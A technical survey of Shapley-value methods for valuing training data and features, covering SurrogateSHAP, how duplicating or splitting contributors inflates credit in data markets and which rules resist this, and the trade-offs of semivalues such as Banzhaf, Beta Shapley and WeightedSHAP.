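For models that generate images from text, the natural contributors are artists, brands or institutions. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) values such contributors without retraining. In its smallest test, with 20 contributors, training and scoring a model for one coalition took almost four hours. Doing this for all 600 coalitions used would have taken 98 days.

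The method uses the model trained on everyone's images to generate pictures only from prompts that name members of the coalition, in proportion to how often those prompts occur in the training data. The coalition's value is the score of these pictures, such as their average aesthetic rating. The method then fits an ensemble of decision trees that predicts a coalition's score from its list of members, and calculates the ensemble's Shapley values exactly with TreeSHAP.

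The shortcut assumes that a model trained only on the coalition would produce much the same images for each member's prompts as the full model does. A painter therefore gets no credit when their images also teach the model to imitate another painter. Average ratings also have the same form as the utility in Tamine and colleagues' theorem. A painter with many pictures gets little credit if the pictures are of typical quality, and can get negative credit if they are rated below average.

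Lu and colleagues compared the shortcut with actual training on 100 coalitions per dataset. As a share of the range of scores, the typical error was 7% for the 20 image classes, 12% for 258 Post-Impressionist painters and 27% for 100 fashion brands. Retraining the same coalition with a different random seed alone produced errors of 5%, 8% and 12%.

They also added up the members' credits in new coalitions, each with half of the contributors, and compared the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the coalitions' real scores. On the 20 classes, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.51 for two measures of image quality, compared with 0.48 and 0.35 for the best competing methods. For the painters it was 0.39 in the table of results and 0.44 in the text, compared with 0.19 for the best competing method. The new method is clearly better, but 0.39 is too low to settle small differences in pay between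 painters. Even exact Shapley values might not reach 1 in this test, because a sum of credits doesn't account for how contributors affect each other.

Lu and colleagues trained an image generator on skin photographs from ten hospitals. In the generated pictures, signs of male or female sex were correlated with signs of melanoma (0.21), though ideally they would be uncorrelated. They used this correlation as the utility, and one hospital got the most credit for it. Many of its photographs showed body hair, which is more common in men and looks dark, like melanoma.

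After this hospital's data was removed and the model retrained, the correlation was only 0.0005. Some hospitals had negative values that offset the others, so this doesn't mean that this hospital had all the credit. The result also needs checking, because the paper gives the remaining correlation a p-value of 0.00039, which would require tens of millions of pictures for a correlation this small.

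### How unequal the measured values are

Jia and colleagues reported an early measurement for 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with test accuracy as the utility. By their figure, the 367 most valuable images had half of the total value, if no value was negative. With equal values, these images would have had 37%. Jia and colleagues called the values "approximately sparse", but the term fits the differences from the average better than the values themselves, and their algorithm uses it in that sense. Most images were close to the average and a few stood out.

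The most equal division of credit that fits this figure has an effective number of about 930, but other divisions that fit it give a single image as much as 21%.

The best-known measurement of credit concentration in language models uses influence scores instead of Shapley values. An influence score estimates how much a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The score is calculated for the full dataset, whereas the Shapley value averages an example's contribution over subsets of every size. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues examined models with up to 52 billion parameters. The highest scores roughly followed a power law, so a few passages had far more influence than most, but the influence on a typical output was still spread over many passages.

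These two findings are compatible because the concentration depends on how quickly the power law falls. If the fraction of passages with a score above $x$ falls like $x^{-3}$ over the whole range, the top 1% of passages account for about 5% of the total score. If it falls like $x^{-1.5}$, they account for 22%.

The newer studies by Ding and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues evaluate their scores mainly with correlations, rankings and removal tests, which do not measure a top-k share or an effective number. In one removal test, Ding and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 85.0% without the 1,500 highest-valued examples, 86.0% without 1,500 random ones and 86.8% without the 1,500 lowest-valued ones. The test set had 872 reviews, so one percentage point is about nine reviews.

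The small loss does not prove that credit was evenly spread, because with diminishing returns the remaining data can make up for much of what is missing. In the example of 71 contributors with a square-root utility, the large owner has 24% of the credit, but removing its data lowers performance by only 16%. The seventy small owners have 76% of the credit, and removing all their data lowers performance by 45%.

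## How copying, splitting and merging contributors changes credit (from 2019)

Data Shapley divides credit among a given list of contributors. In a data market, owners can change this list by opening a second account, spreading their data over several accounts, or pooling it with other owners' data. Since copying a file and opening an account cost almost nothing, the credit for a dataset can depend on how its owner registers it.

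### Selling the same data twice

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, design a market in which, for example, shops sell counts of passers-by and logistics companies pay for more accurate demand forecasts. Suppose sellers A and B have identical data. Whichever joins first adds all the value, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. If A registers a second copy under another name, each of the three accounts comes first in a third of the join orders. A's two accounts now get 2/3 and B gets 1/3, although the forecast is no better. With $k$ extra copies, A gets $(k+1)/(k+2)$.

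Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, derive the general case. They assume that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the same data. Only the first of an owner's accounts to join can then earn credit, and the more accounts the owner has, the earlier the first one tends to join. If there were $n$ owners before the copying, the copier's accounts together get

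$$\phi^{\text{tot}}(k) = \frac{k+1}{n+k}\sum_{c=0}^{n-1}\frac{\binom{n-1}{c}}{\binom{n+k-1}{c}}\,z(c)$$

where $z(c)$ is the owner's average marginal contribution to coalitions of $c$ other owners. In an example with three owners, these averages are 3, 2 and 1. Without copies they have equal weight, so the owner gets 2. One copy changes the weights to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 2.33, and a second copy gives 2.5. As the number of copies grows, the total approaches 3, which is what the data is worth alone.

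Under diminishing returns, a contributor never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Han and colleagues prove that, in this case, an extra copy never lowers the copier's total credit and the first copy brings the largest gain. When data has value only above a threshold, copying can lower that total, because data added early may be worthless by itself.

### Dividing one dataset among several accounts

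Splitting differs from copying because each account holds different data. In the example of 71 contributors, the large owner can divide its 30 units among 30 accounts with one unit each. All 100 accounts are then the same size, so the large owner gets 30% of the credit under every utility that depends only on total size.

| Large owner's accounts | Its credit with a square-root utility | Its credit with a threshold at 51 units |
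|---|---|---|
| One account with 30 units | 24.0% | 42.3% |
| Two accounts with 15 different units each | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Thirty accounts with 1 unit each | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Two accounts with the same 30 units | 27.9% | 41.7% |
| Ten accounts with the same 30 units | 38.5% | 3.8% |
| Ever more accounts with the same 30 units | towards 54.8% | towards 0% |

A complete split increases the owner's credit if the owner had less than 30% of the credit before, and reduces it if the owner had more. The owner therefore usually gains credit by splitting its data when returns are diminishing, but loses credit by splitting when there is a threshold in the middle of the range.

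A complete split can reduce an owner's credit even when utility has diminishing returns. Suppose performance rises evenly up to 71 units and then stays flat. The large owner gets 33.6% of the credit with one account and would get less after a complete split. Copying would still increase its credit.

Merging has the opposite effects. If the seventy small owners form a single company, their joint credit under the square-root utility falls from 76% to 64%. Under the threshold utility, it rises from 58% to 100%, because the company's 70 units meet the threshold without the large owner.

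A complete split also makes the credit look less concentrated. The effective number of accounts is 100, whatever the utility. Someone who knew that thirty of the accounts had the same owner, and combined their credit, would get 10.3.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls splitting a dataset to gain credit a "shell company attack". In its introductory example, two groups have 100 training samples each, and one divides itself into two, three or four accounts. The model has to tell apart two clouds of points whose centres are six standard deviations apart. An ideal classifier would be right 99.9% of the time, and 25 samples, a quarter of one group's data, should be nearly enough to match it. When each account's data is sufficient by itself, splitting works almost like copying. Whichever account joins first should therefore get almost all the credit, and the divided group's share should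 rise from 1/2 to roughly 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively.

### Columns and groups of features

Developers make similar choices when they prepare features for a model. They often turn a category such as region into one-hot columns, one per region, so that each row has a 1 in the column for its region and 0 in the rest. SHAP then credits each column separately, and many users add up these credits to get the credit for region.

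Suppose a lender approves only applicants with a high income who live in the north. Two formulas for this rule are

$$\text{income} \times \text{north} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{income} \times \text{north} \times (1 - \text{south})$$

The two formulas agree for every real applicant, because nobody lives in both regions. Their attributions differ when we explain the approval of a northern applicant with a high income against a baseline of a southern applicant with a low income. Under the first formula, income and the northern column get 1/2 each. Under the second, income and both region columns are all necessary for approval, so each gets 1/3, and region gets 2/3 in total.

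The alternative is to treat the columns as one contributor, so they always change together. Region then gets 1/2 with either formula, because the model never receives an applicant who lives in two regions or in none.

Summing the separate credits of a group's columns can give a different result from treating the group as one contributor. If a joint effect (a Harsanyi dividend) needs $r$ columns from the group and $s$ features outside it, summing gives the group a fraction $r/(r+s)$ of the effect, while treating the group as one contributor gives it $1/(1+s)$. These fractions are equal if the effect involves only one column from the group or no outside features. The results also agree for a linear model with the marginal value function, because it has no joint effects.

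With the conditional value function, a group's credit can differ from the sum of its members' credits even in a linear model. For the model $3x_1 + x_2$, with a correlation of 0.5 between the features, the conditional credits at $x = (1,1)$ are 2.5 and 1.5. Adding a copy of the second feature that the model does not use raises the two copies' combined credit to 1.83 and lowers the first feature's credit to 2.17. Treating the copies as one group restores the original credits.

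Grouping also affects measures of concentration. Ten columns with equal credit have an effective number of 10, but grouping them into two sets of five reduces it to 2. When credits have mixed signs, the result also depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after adding the credits in a group. Two columns with credits of 2 and −1.5 contribute 3.5 to the absolute total in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

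### Paying less for similar data

The remedy of Agarwal and colleagues is to multiply each Shapley value by a penalty for similarity to other data:

$$\psi_i = \phi_i\,\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\sum_{j \ne i} s_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, such as the cosine similarity of two data series, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if $\lambda = \ln 2$, copying doesn't increase a contributor's total credit, apart from a small sampling error. At this value, each exact duplicate halves an account's credit.

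In the example with two identical sellers, this gives A and B 1/4 each before any copying and leaves half of the revenue undistributed. If A then adds a copy, its two accounts together get 1/6, so A has no financial reason to copy. But B loses twice as much as A, falling from 1/4 to 1/12, so a seller willing to lose some money can inflict a larger loss on a competitor.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no payment rule can both pay out all the revenue and resist copying. In the two-seller example, the copy leaves the market with three identical accounts, which must be paid equally. If all the revenue is paid out, each account gets 1/3, so the seller with two accounts gets 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it would have had without the copy.

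The penalty also affects honest sellers whose data is similar. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, study nine wind farms in South Carolina, all within 150 km of each other. Neighbouring farms have related output because they share weather, and a similarity penalty would lower their pay. Agarwal and colleagues see this as an advantage because the penalty encourages sellers to offer information that nobody else has. They ran no experiments measuring how much revenue would go unpaid in practice.

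*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) treats the penalty as a heuristic and instead changes the market so that every participant both buys and sells. This works only if each seller has its own prediction task, a requirement that Falconer and colleagues regard as a practical obstacle.

### Giving small coalitions less weight

Copying increases an owner's credit because the first of the owner's accounts to join tends to do so early, when few others are present. Han and colleagues therefore look at semivalues that give less weight to small coalitions. They prove that, under diminishing returns, a semivalue resists copying exactly when no number of copies increases the combined weight of coalitions up to any given size.

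The Shapley value fails this test, but the Banzhaf value, which counts every coalition equally, passes it. If an owner adds one extra copy, each of its two accounts gets credit only in the half of all coalitions that lack the other, so their total stays the same. Every further copy halves the credit of each account. With $k$ extra copies, the owner gets $(k+1)/2^k$ of its original credit, which is 75% with two extra copies and 2% with nine.

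Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value". If a coalition contains fewer than about half of the other contributors, this method lowers its Shapley weight to that of a middle-sized coalition. Leave-one-out also resists copying, but it gives A and B no credit even if both are honest, because removing only one of them doesn't make the model worse.

| Rule | A, before and after copying | B, before and after | Total paid, before and after |
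|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1, 1 |
| Similarity penalty, $\lambda = \ln 2$ | 1/4, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/12 | 1/2, 1/4 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 3/4 |
| Robust Shapley value | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/6 | 1, 1/2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A can halve B's pay without reducing its own. The protection against copying also depends on leaving part of the budget unspent. After the copying, A receives 2/3 of the credit paid out under each of the first four rules, because it holds two of the three identical accounts. A market that scaled the payments up to spend the whole budget would make copying profitable again.

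Han and colleagues tested the rules on forest data and two image datasets, with three to five honest owners and one copier. An owner's average marginal contribution fell as coalitions grew, and copies added almost nothing once the others had joined, as the theory assumes. The copier's share of the payments rose with each copy under the Shapley value in every experiment, but not under the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley value. Leave-one-out gave erratic results because it depends on a single comparison between two trained models. The owners' data overlapped only partly in these experiments, so even the payment shares stayed limited, unlike when sellers are identical.

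### Paying only for data the model uses

Falconer and colleagues keep the Shapley value but replace the conditional value function with the marginal one. They trace the problem in earlier feature markets to the conditional version, which can credit features the model doesn't use.

Their proof covers linear regression and a copy made by adding random noise to the original. The noise contains no information about the target, so with enough data the regression gives the copy a coefficient of zero. The copy then earns nothing and everyone else's pay stays the same, so copying can't hurt a competitor, and all the revenue still goes to the sellers.

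This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the noise lets the model distinguish the copy from the original. The proof doesn't apply to an exact copy. The regression of Falconer and colleagues starts from the same assumptions about every coefficient, so if A and B have identical features and A adds an exact duplicate, all three columns get equal coefficients. A gets 2/3 again. A market can easily detect exact duplicates, but it can't determine from the data alone who owns them.

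Falconer and colleagues also argue that the marginal version suits a live market, because it pays most for the features whose absence would damage the forecast most. They compare this to payments that keep reserve power stations available. The usual drawback is that the marginal version evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of features. When features are strongly correlated and observations are few, the coefficients are also unstable, which makes the payments unstable.

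### Valuing records instead of accounts

A market can make splitting data across accounts pointless simply by calculating a Shapley value for every record and paying each owner the sum for its records. The payments still add up to the total. But a large owner loses the extra credit that a block of data can earn when value depends on reaching a threshold, and the market has to value every record instead of every owner.

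This doesn't stop copying, since copies are additional records. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) also treats account splitting and copying as separate problems. It says that the axioms of the group value in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* defeat account splitting, and proposes combining them with a step that clusters copied content before valuation. It also notes that an older method, which values data by the volume it covers, resists copying but does not address splits or paraphrased copies.

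Clustering protects owners of different data, because a hundred copies of one record no longer count as a hundred contributors. But someone still has to divide the cluster's credit. If the cluster contains two accounts owned by A and one owned by B, dividing the credit equally among accounts gives A 2/3 of it.

### Whether identical data deserves identical pay

Symmetry is easy to defend when two owners obtained the same data independently. For example, two hospitals may each have paid for the same measurements, and a model learns equally well from either set. The value function does not depend on who uploaded first, and paying only the first hospital would reward speed instead of usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues reject leave-one-out on similar grounds, because it gives no credit to identical features that may be very valuable together.

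In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that symmetry, though reasonable at first sight, gives someone who copies data as much credit as the person who created it. They think the originator should get all the credit. Their paper belongs to a line of work in which originals can join the coalition before their copies.

Equal rewards can also discourage cooperation. *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a member's reward falls from 1 to 1/2 if they invite someone with the same abilities. A data owner who knows of another source of the same data has the same reason not to disclose it.

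The example of the seller with two accounts is a weaker argument against symmetry, because the 2/3 comes from applying symmetry to accounts instead of owners. If the market verified identities and counted A as one contributor, A would get 1/2 however many copies it uploaded. Verification wouldn't help if B had copied A's data and sold it under its own name, because B would still get 1/2. The market would need evidence of where the data came from to distinguish B from a hospital that made the same measurements itself.

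## Weighting coalitions by their size (Banzhaf, Beta Shapley and WeightedSHAP)

Researchers have changed the weights of coalition sizes to resist copying and to obtain rankings that are less noisy or more useful. These changes can greatly affect how concentrated the credit is. In the voting game with 71 contributors and a quota of 51, the large contributor gets 42% of the credit under Shapley's rule and 99% under Banzhaf's.

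### Semivalues

Let $\Delta_i(s)$ be the average amount that contributor $i$ adds to coalitions of $s$ others. A semivalue is a weighted average of these amounts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} p_s\,\Delta_i(s), \qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} p_s = 1$$

The weights $p_s$ are the same for every contributor. In 1981 Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber characterised these rules as the ones that satisfy Shapley's axioms without efficiency. Wang and Jia (2022) restate the theorem for training data in *Data Banzhaf*. Symmetry and linearity are unchanged. The null player axiom is slightly stronger. It requires that a contributor who adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition gets $c$, so the weights must sum to 1.

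| Rule | Weight $p_s$ of coalitions with $s$ others |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | $1/n$ |
| Banzhaf value | $\binom{n-1}{s}/2^{n-1}$ |
| Leave-one-out | 1 if $s = n-1$, otherwise 0 |
| Beta($\alpha,\beta$)-Shapley | $\binom{n-1}{s}\,B(s+\beta,\ n-1-s+\alpha)\,/\,B(\alpha,\beta)$ |

The last rule is from *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021), where $B$ is the beta function, $B(a,b) = \int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}dt$. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. A larger $\alpha$ shifts weight towards small coalitions, and a larger $\beta$ shifts it towards large ones.

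All four rules can be described as building a coalition at random, with each of the other contributors joining independently with the same probability $t$. The rules differ in how they choose $t$. The Shapley value draws it uniformly between 0 and 1, Beta Shapley draws it from a beta distribution, the Banzhaf value always uses 1/2, and leave-one-out always uses 1. For Beta(16,1), $t$ averages 1/17, so one contributor out of 71 joins about four others on average. The average is 35 under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value, but Banzhaf coalitions are rarely much larger or smaller than that.

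### Why the credits need normalising

Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues are identical if their values sum to the same total in every game. Any semivalue other than Shapley's therefore gives the wrong total in some games.

To compare how much two rules concentrate credit, each value must be divided by the sum of the values under its rule. In the three-voter game, the largest voter's Banzhaf value is 3/4 and its Shapley value is 2/3. The Banzhaf values add up to 5/4, so the largest voter's share is 60%, compared with 67% under Shapley's rule.

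### The 71 contributors again

With a quota of 51, the large contributor is decisive if the coalition it joins has between 21 and 50 small contributors. Under the Banzhaf value, each of the 70 small contributors is in the coalition with probability 1/2. The number in the coalition averages 35, with a standard deviation of 4.2. It falls between 21 and 50 with probability 0.9997, which is therefore the large contributor's Banzhaf value.

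A small contributor is decisive only if the others have exactly 50 units, either from the large contributor and 20 small ones or from 50 small ones. The probability of this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\binom{69}{20} + \binom{69}{50}}{2^{69}} = \frac{\binom{70}{20}}{2^{70}} \approx 0.00014$$

The seventy small contributors together get 0.0096. The large contributor's normalised share is $0.9997/(0.9997+0.0096)$, or 99.0%, and the effective number of contributors is 1.02. Shapley's rule instead gives coalitions with 5 or 65 small contributors, where the large contributor isn't decisive, as much weight as those with 35.

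This doesn't mean that the Banzhaf value always concentrates credit. A higher quota reverses the result.

| Quota | Sum of the Banzhaf values | Large contributor's Banzhaf share | Effective number (Banzhaf) | Large contributor's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.009 | 99.0% | 1.02 | 42.3% |
| 67 | 3.50 | 10.3% | 45.3 | 42.3% |
| 80 | 0.0071 | 3.1% | 69.5 | 29.6% |

The large contributor and half of the small ones have 65 units together. When the quota is close to 65, a single unit often decides whether a typical coalition wins, so the small contributors gain a lot of credit. At a quota of 80, hardly any random coalition comes near the quota, and all the Banzhaf values are tiny. As the sums show, the raw values would be misleading, because the large contributor's value is then only 0.0002 but still more than twice a small contributor's.

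*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) measures distances between rules for assigning credit across all games with a given number of players. With four players, only about 1% of the squared distance from the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value is movement towards equal division, but that fraction approaches one half as the number of players grows. Moving from Shapley to Banzhaf is therefore not simply a way of making credit more equal.

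The direction is more predictable when the value rises smoothly with diminishing returns. The next table uses the same contributors and normalises all shares.

| Rule | Large share, threshold at 51 | Large share, $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ units | Sum of the values for $\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1)-Shapley | 16.2% | 13.2% | 31.5 |
| Shapley value | 42.3% | 24.0% | 10.0 |
| Banzhaf value | 99.0% | 29.5% | 7.3 |
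| Leave-one-out | no one gets credit | 31.8% | 5.1 |

With the square root, the large contributor's advantage over a small one grows with coalition size, so rules that give more weight to small coalitions make the credit more equal. With the threshold, leave-one-out gives everyone zero because the coalition still has at least 70 units after any one contributor leaves.

### The case for small coalitions in data valuation

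Kwon and Zou favour small coalitions because an extra training example makes a visible difference only when there are few others. They show that, under mild conditions, the change in a log-likelihood utility shrinks roughly with the square of the number of examples. Shapley's rule gives the faint signal from large coalitions as much weight as the clear signal from small ones.

They support this with a result about the variance of an example's average contribution when the other examples are drawn at random. For a coalition that has $j$ members after the example joins, the variance is approximately

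$$\frac{j^2\zeta_1}{n}$$

where $\zeta_1$ measures how much one other example affects the contribution. They conclude that the signal falls relative to the noise as $j$ grows. The formula alone does not prove it, because $\zeta_1$ can shrink as well, and the theorem covers only coalitions much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. The better evidence comes from their simulations with 500 examples, where the ratio of signal to noise did generally fall with coalition size.

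In another test, they flipped the labels of 10% of 200 training examples. Correctly labelled and mislabelled examples made clearly different contributions to small coalitions, but their contributions to coalitions of more than 150 members were indistinguishable on all four datasets shown.

Their main experiment, from 2021, used logistic regression on 15 classification datasets, again with 10% of the labels flipped. They clustered the values into two groups and counted an example as suspicious if its value was below the lower group's centre. The F1 score combines the share of suspicious examples that were really mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that the method found. In a second task, they trained on a quarter of the data, choosing valuable examples more often.

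| Method | Average F1 for finding wrong labels | Average accuracy with a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to one other example | 0.442 | 75.0% |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 75.7% |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 75.7% |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 74.9% |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 61.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 56.4% |
| Random choice | – | 72.2% |

Rules that favour large coalitions did much worse than data Shapley, and worse than random choice in the second task. The gain from favouring small coalitions was modest by comparison. Using only coalitions of one other example also lowered the scores, because training often fails with so little data. On real labelling errors in CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, Beta(16,1) reached an F1 score of 0.307 for the three pairs of classes with the most errors, compared with 0.273 for a specialised error-detection method.

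The best weights also depended on the task. When Kwon and Zou removed examples from the full dataset, starting with the least valuable, data Shapley did slightly better than Beta Shapley. They explain that contributions to large coalitions matter here because removal starts from a large coalition.

### The case for Banzhaf when training is noisy

Unlike logistic regression, a neural network usually turns out differently each time it is trained on the same data, because training depends on a random starting point and on the order of the examples. Wang and Jia tested how this affects rankings of 20 CIFAR10 photographs, five of them mislabelled, by estimating the values in five runs with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, but only 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings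 were almost entirely noise.

The theoretical explanation starts from two examples, $i$ and $j$, where $i$ adds at least $\tau$ more than $j$ on average at every coalition size. Any semivalue with non-negative weights then ranks $i$ above $j$. The safety margin is the smallest total error in the coalition values that could reverse such a ranking, where total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ coalitions.

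| Rule | Safety margin | With 71 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $\tau$ |
| Shapley value | $\tau(n-1)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}$ | $49\tau$ |
| Banzhaf value | $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ | about 24 billion $\tau$ |

Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger margin than Banzhaf's. Errors reverse a ranking most easily when they fall on the coalitions with the highest weights. The Shapley value gives a very high weight to each coalition that is nearly empty or nearly full, because there are few coalitions of those sizes. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so an error in one coalition affects it no more than an equal error in another.

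The figure of 24 billion is less extreme when spread over $2^{71}$ coalitions, since it allows a typical error of almost $\tau/2$ per coalition without any risk to the ranking. Ordinary training noise is not concentrated on the most sensitive coalitions, so the ratio between the margins is a poor guide to the practical advantage. Wang and Jia acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee may be too strict when the source of the noise is known.

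The Banzhaf value is also easier to estimate. One can sample coalitions at random and subtract the average score of those without an example from the average score of those with it:

$$\hat\phi_i = \text{average of } v(S) \text{ with } i \;-\; \text{average of } v(S) \text{ without } i$$

Every trained model then helps to estimate the value of every example. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that allows this simple method. The method reduces their bound on the number of models needed by a factor of $n$.

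They also repeated the two practical tasks from the *Beta Shapley* experiments on 13 datasets, this time with neural networks. When more valuable examples were more likely to be selected during training, Banzhaf values gave the best accuracy on 11 datasets, including one tie. The differences were usually small. On CIFAR10, accuracy was 64.2% with Banzhaf values, 63.5% with Shapley values and 60.9% without weighting.

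The results for finding mislabelled examples were mixed. Wang and Jia describe the Banzhaf value as the best overall, but it came first on only six of the 13 datasets. Its average F1 score was 0.33, slightly below the Shapley value's 0.35. The Banzhaf value beat Shapley on all four of the larger datasets, but Shapley led by a wide margin on some of the smaller ones, such as credit card fraud (0.65 against 0.47). A stable ranking does not necessarily put the mislabelled examples at the bottom. Beta Shapley was left out of the comparison on the larger datasets because its weights were numerically unstable with 1,000 or more examples.

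### The case for unequal weights in feature attribution

For features, large coalitions may be the most informative. Kwon and Zou argued in *WeightedSHAP* (2022) that Shapley's equal weights can rank features in the wrong order. Their test reveals a model's features one at a time, starting with the highest absolute credit, and after each step compares the expected prediction with the model's prediction when all features are known. The sum of the absolute errors is the "area under the prediction recovery error curve" (AUP), and a lower AUP means a better order.

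One of their two-feature models shows how Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. Let $f = 1.5x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6, and take the input $(1, -2)$, for which the prediction is −0.5. The expected prediction is 2.1 given only the first feature, which is off by 2.6, and −3.8 given only the second, which is off by 3.3. The first feature therefore recovers the prediction better, but the second ranks higher because its Shapley credit is larger in magnitude (−3.2, compared with 2.7).

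Leave-one-out gives the two features credits of 3.3 and −2.6, which puts them in the right order. It always orders two features correctly, because removing one leaves exactly the error of knowing only the other. The test's design therefore favours leave-one-out in this case. It is also debatable whether either feature helps at this input, because the prediction with neither would be 0, which is off by only 0.5.

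With 100 features, leave-one-out no longer has this guarantee, but it still did better than the Shapley value in a simulation with linear models and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair of features. Its average AUP was 1.49, compared with 1.65 for the Shapley value. However, it was harder to estimate, with an average relative error of 9.23 compared with 6.16.

As a compromise, WeightedSHAP estimates the average contribution at each coalition size, tries several sets of size weights, and keeps the set that scores best on a criterion the user chooses. In the simulation, this lowered the AUP to 0.77, with an estimation error of 7.90. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the method picks the weights with the lowest AUP for each input and Shapley's equal weights are among its options. Its AUP therefore can't be higher than that of the Shapley value calculated from the same estimates.

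Comparisons with real outcomes are more informative, because the method does not use those outcomes to choose the weights. Kwon and Zou tested four regression and four classification datasets with 13 sets of weights. On an aircraft wing noise dataset, the method's ten highest-ranked features gave a mean squared error of 0.53. The Shapley order did not get an error that low with any number of features. On the fraud dataset, they measured AUC, the probability that the model scores a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one. The method's top 14 features reached an AUC of 0.995, which was also better than the Shapley order achieved with any number of features.

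The WeightedSHAP paper shows handwritten digits on which WeightedSHAP highlights a decisive stroke that SHAP misses, but it selected images on which the two methods differed strongly.

Choosing new weights for every input makes explanations harder to compare, a drawback the AUP does not measure. With fixed weights, the credits satisfy linearity and can be compared between inputs. If one applicant's credits come mostly from small coalitions and another's mostly from large ones, a difference in concentration may reflect the weights instead of the model.

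### Faster estimates with FW-Shapley

Beta Shapley and WeightedSHAP need many evaluations for every set of credits. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) train a neural network to predict the credits directly. They call the credits "weighted Shapley values", a name that game theorists normally use for rules with priority weights.

The method extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP. It multiplies each coalition's regression weight by the Beta Shapley weight for its size, then trains the network to minimise the weighted error without using correct credits as training targets. The connection to Beta Shapley is approximate and holds only when the number of contributors is much larger than both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The formula at the end of the proof also adds the same constant to every contributor's value. This constant leaves the ranking unchanged but can alter the credit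 shares, so the scores are safer for ranking than for measuring concentration.

Panda and colleagues tested feature attribution by revealing an image's pixels in order of credit and recording how often the classifier was right. On average, their method scored 27% higher than FastSHAP, an earlier network that predicts ordinary Shapley values. Both methods took 1.42 seconds for 1,000 images.

For data valuation on a set of street-number photographs, the method took 1.3 minutes, plus 30 minutes to train the network. KNN-Shapley, a fast method that uses nearest neighbours, took 456 minutes, so the overall speedup was about 14 times. Both methods found a similar proportion of wrong labels. As in KNN-Shapley, the utility in this test was a vote among nearest neighbours rather than the accuracy of retrained networks, and no exact values were available for comparison. The experiment therefore shows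 that the scores are quick to compute and useful for finding wrong labels, but it doesn't show that they are close to the true Beta Shapley values.

Panda and colleagues warn that setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ too high puts nearly all the weight on a narrow range of coalition sizes, so they limit both to 16. With 71 contributors, Beta(16,1) already gives 19% of the weight to joining an empty coalition. Beta(100,1) would give it 59%, so the credit would mostly measure what each contributor is worth alone.

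### Whether tuned weights still divide credit fairly

Credits change meaning when size weights are chosen because they help find more wrong labels or recover predictions from fewer features. Shapley's weights follow from axioms about dividing a total, but weights tuned on a downstream score have no such justification. A contributor who loses credit because of the tuned weights could reasonably object that better error detection doesn't justify paying them less.

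Kwon and Zou reply that efficiency is not essential in machine learning, because many uses need only a ranking. Multiplying all Shapley values by a constant breaks efficiency but leaves their order unchanged, so a useful ranking does not need efficiency. Other size weights can change the order as well as the total, however, so this argument doesn't show that they are better. The case for them has to rest on experiments. That is enough for someone cleaning a dataset, because a score that finds more errors is useful to them whether or not it divides credit fairly.

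For payments, normalising the credits restores the total but breaks linearity, so data owners would have good reason to argue about whether to divide payments separately or together. Suppose the 71 contributors have two contracts, one paying 1 if they deliver at least 51 units and the other paying 1 if they deliver at least 80. Under the normalised Banzhaf value, the large contributor gets 0.99 from the first and 0.03 from the second, or 1.02 in total. If they add the two contracts together and divide the total of 2 once, the large contributor gets 1.97, because its Banzhaf value in the first contract is far larger than all the values in the second. Under Shapley's rule it gets 0.72 either way.

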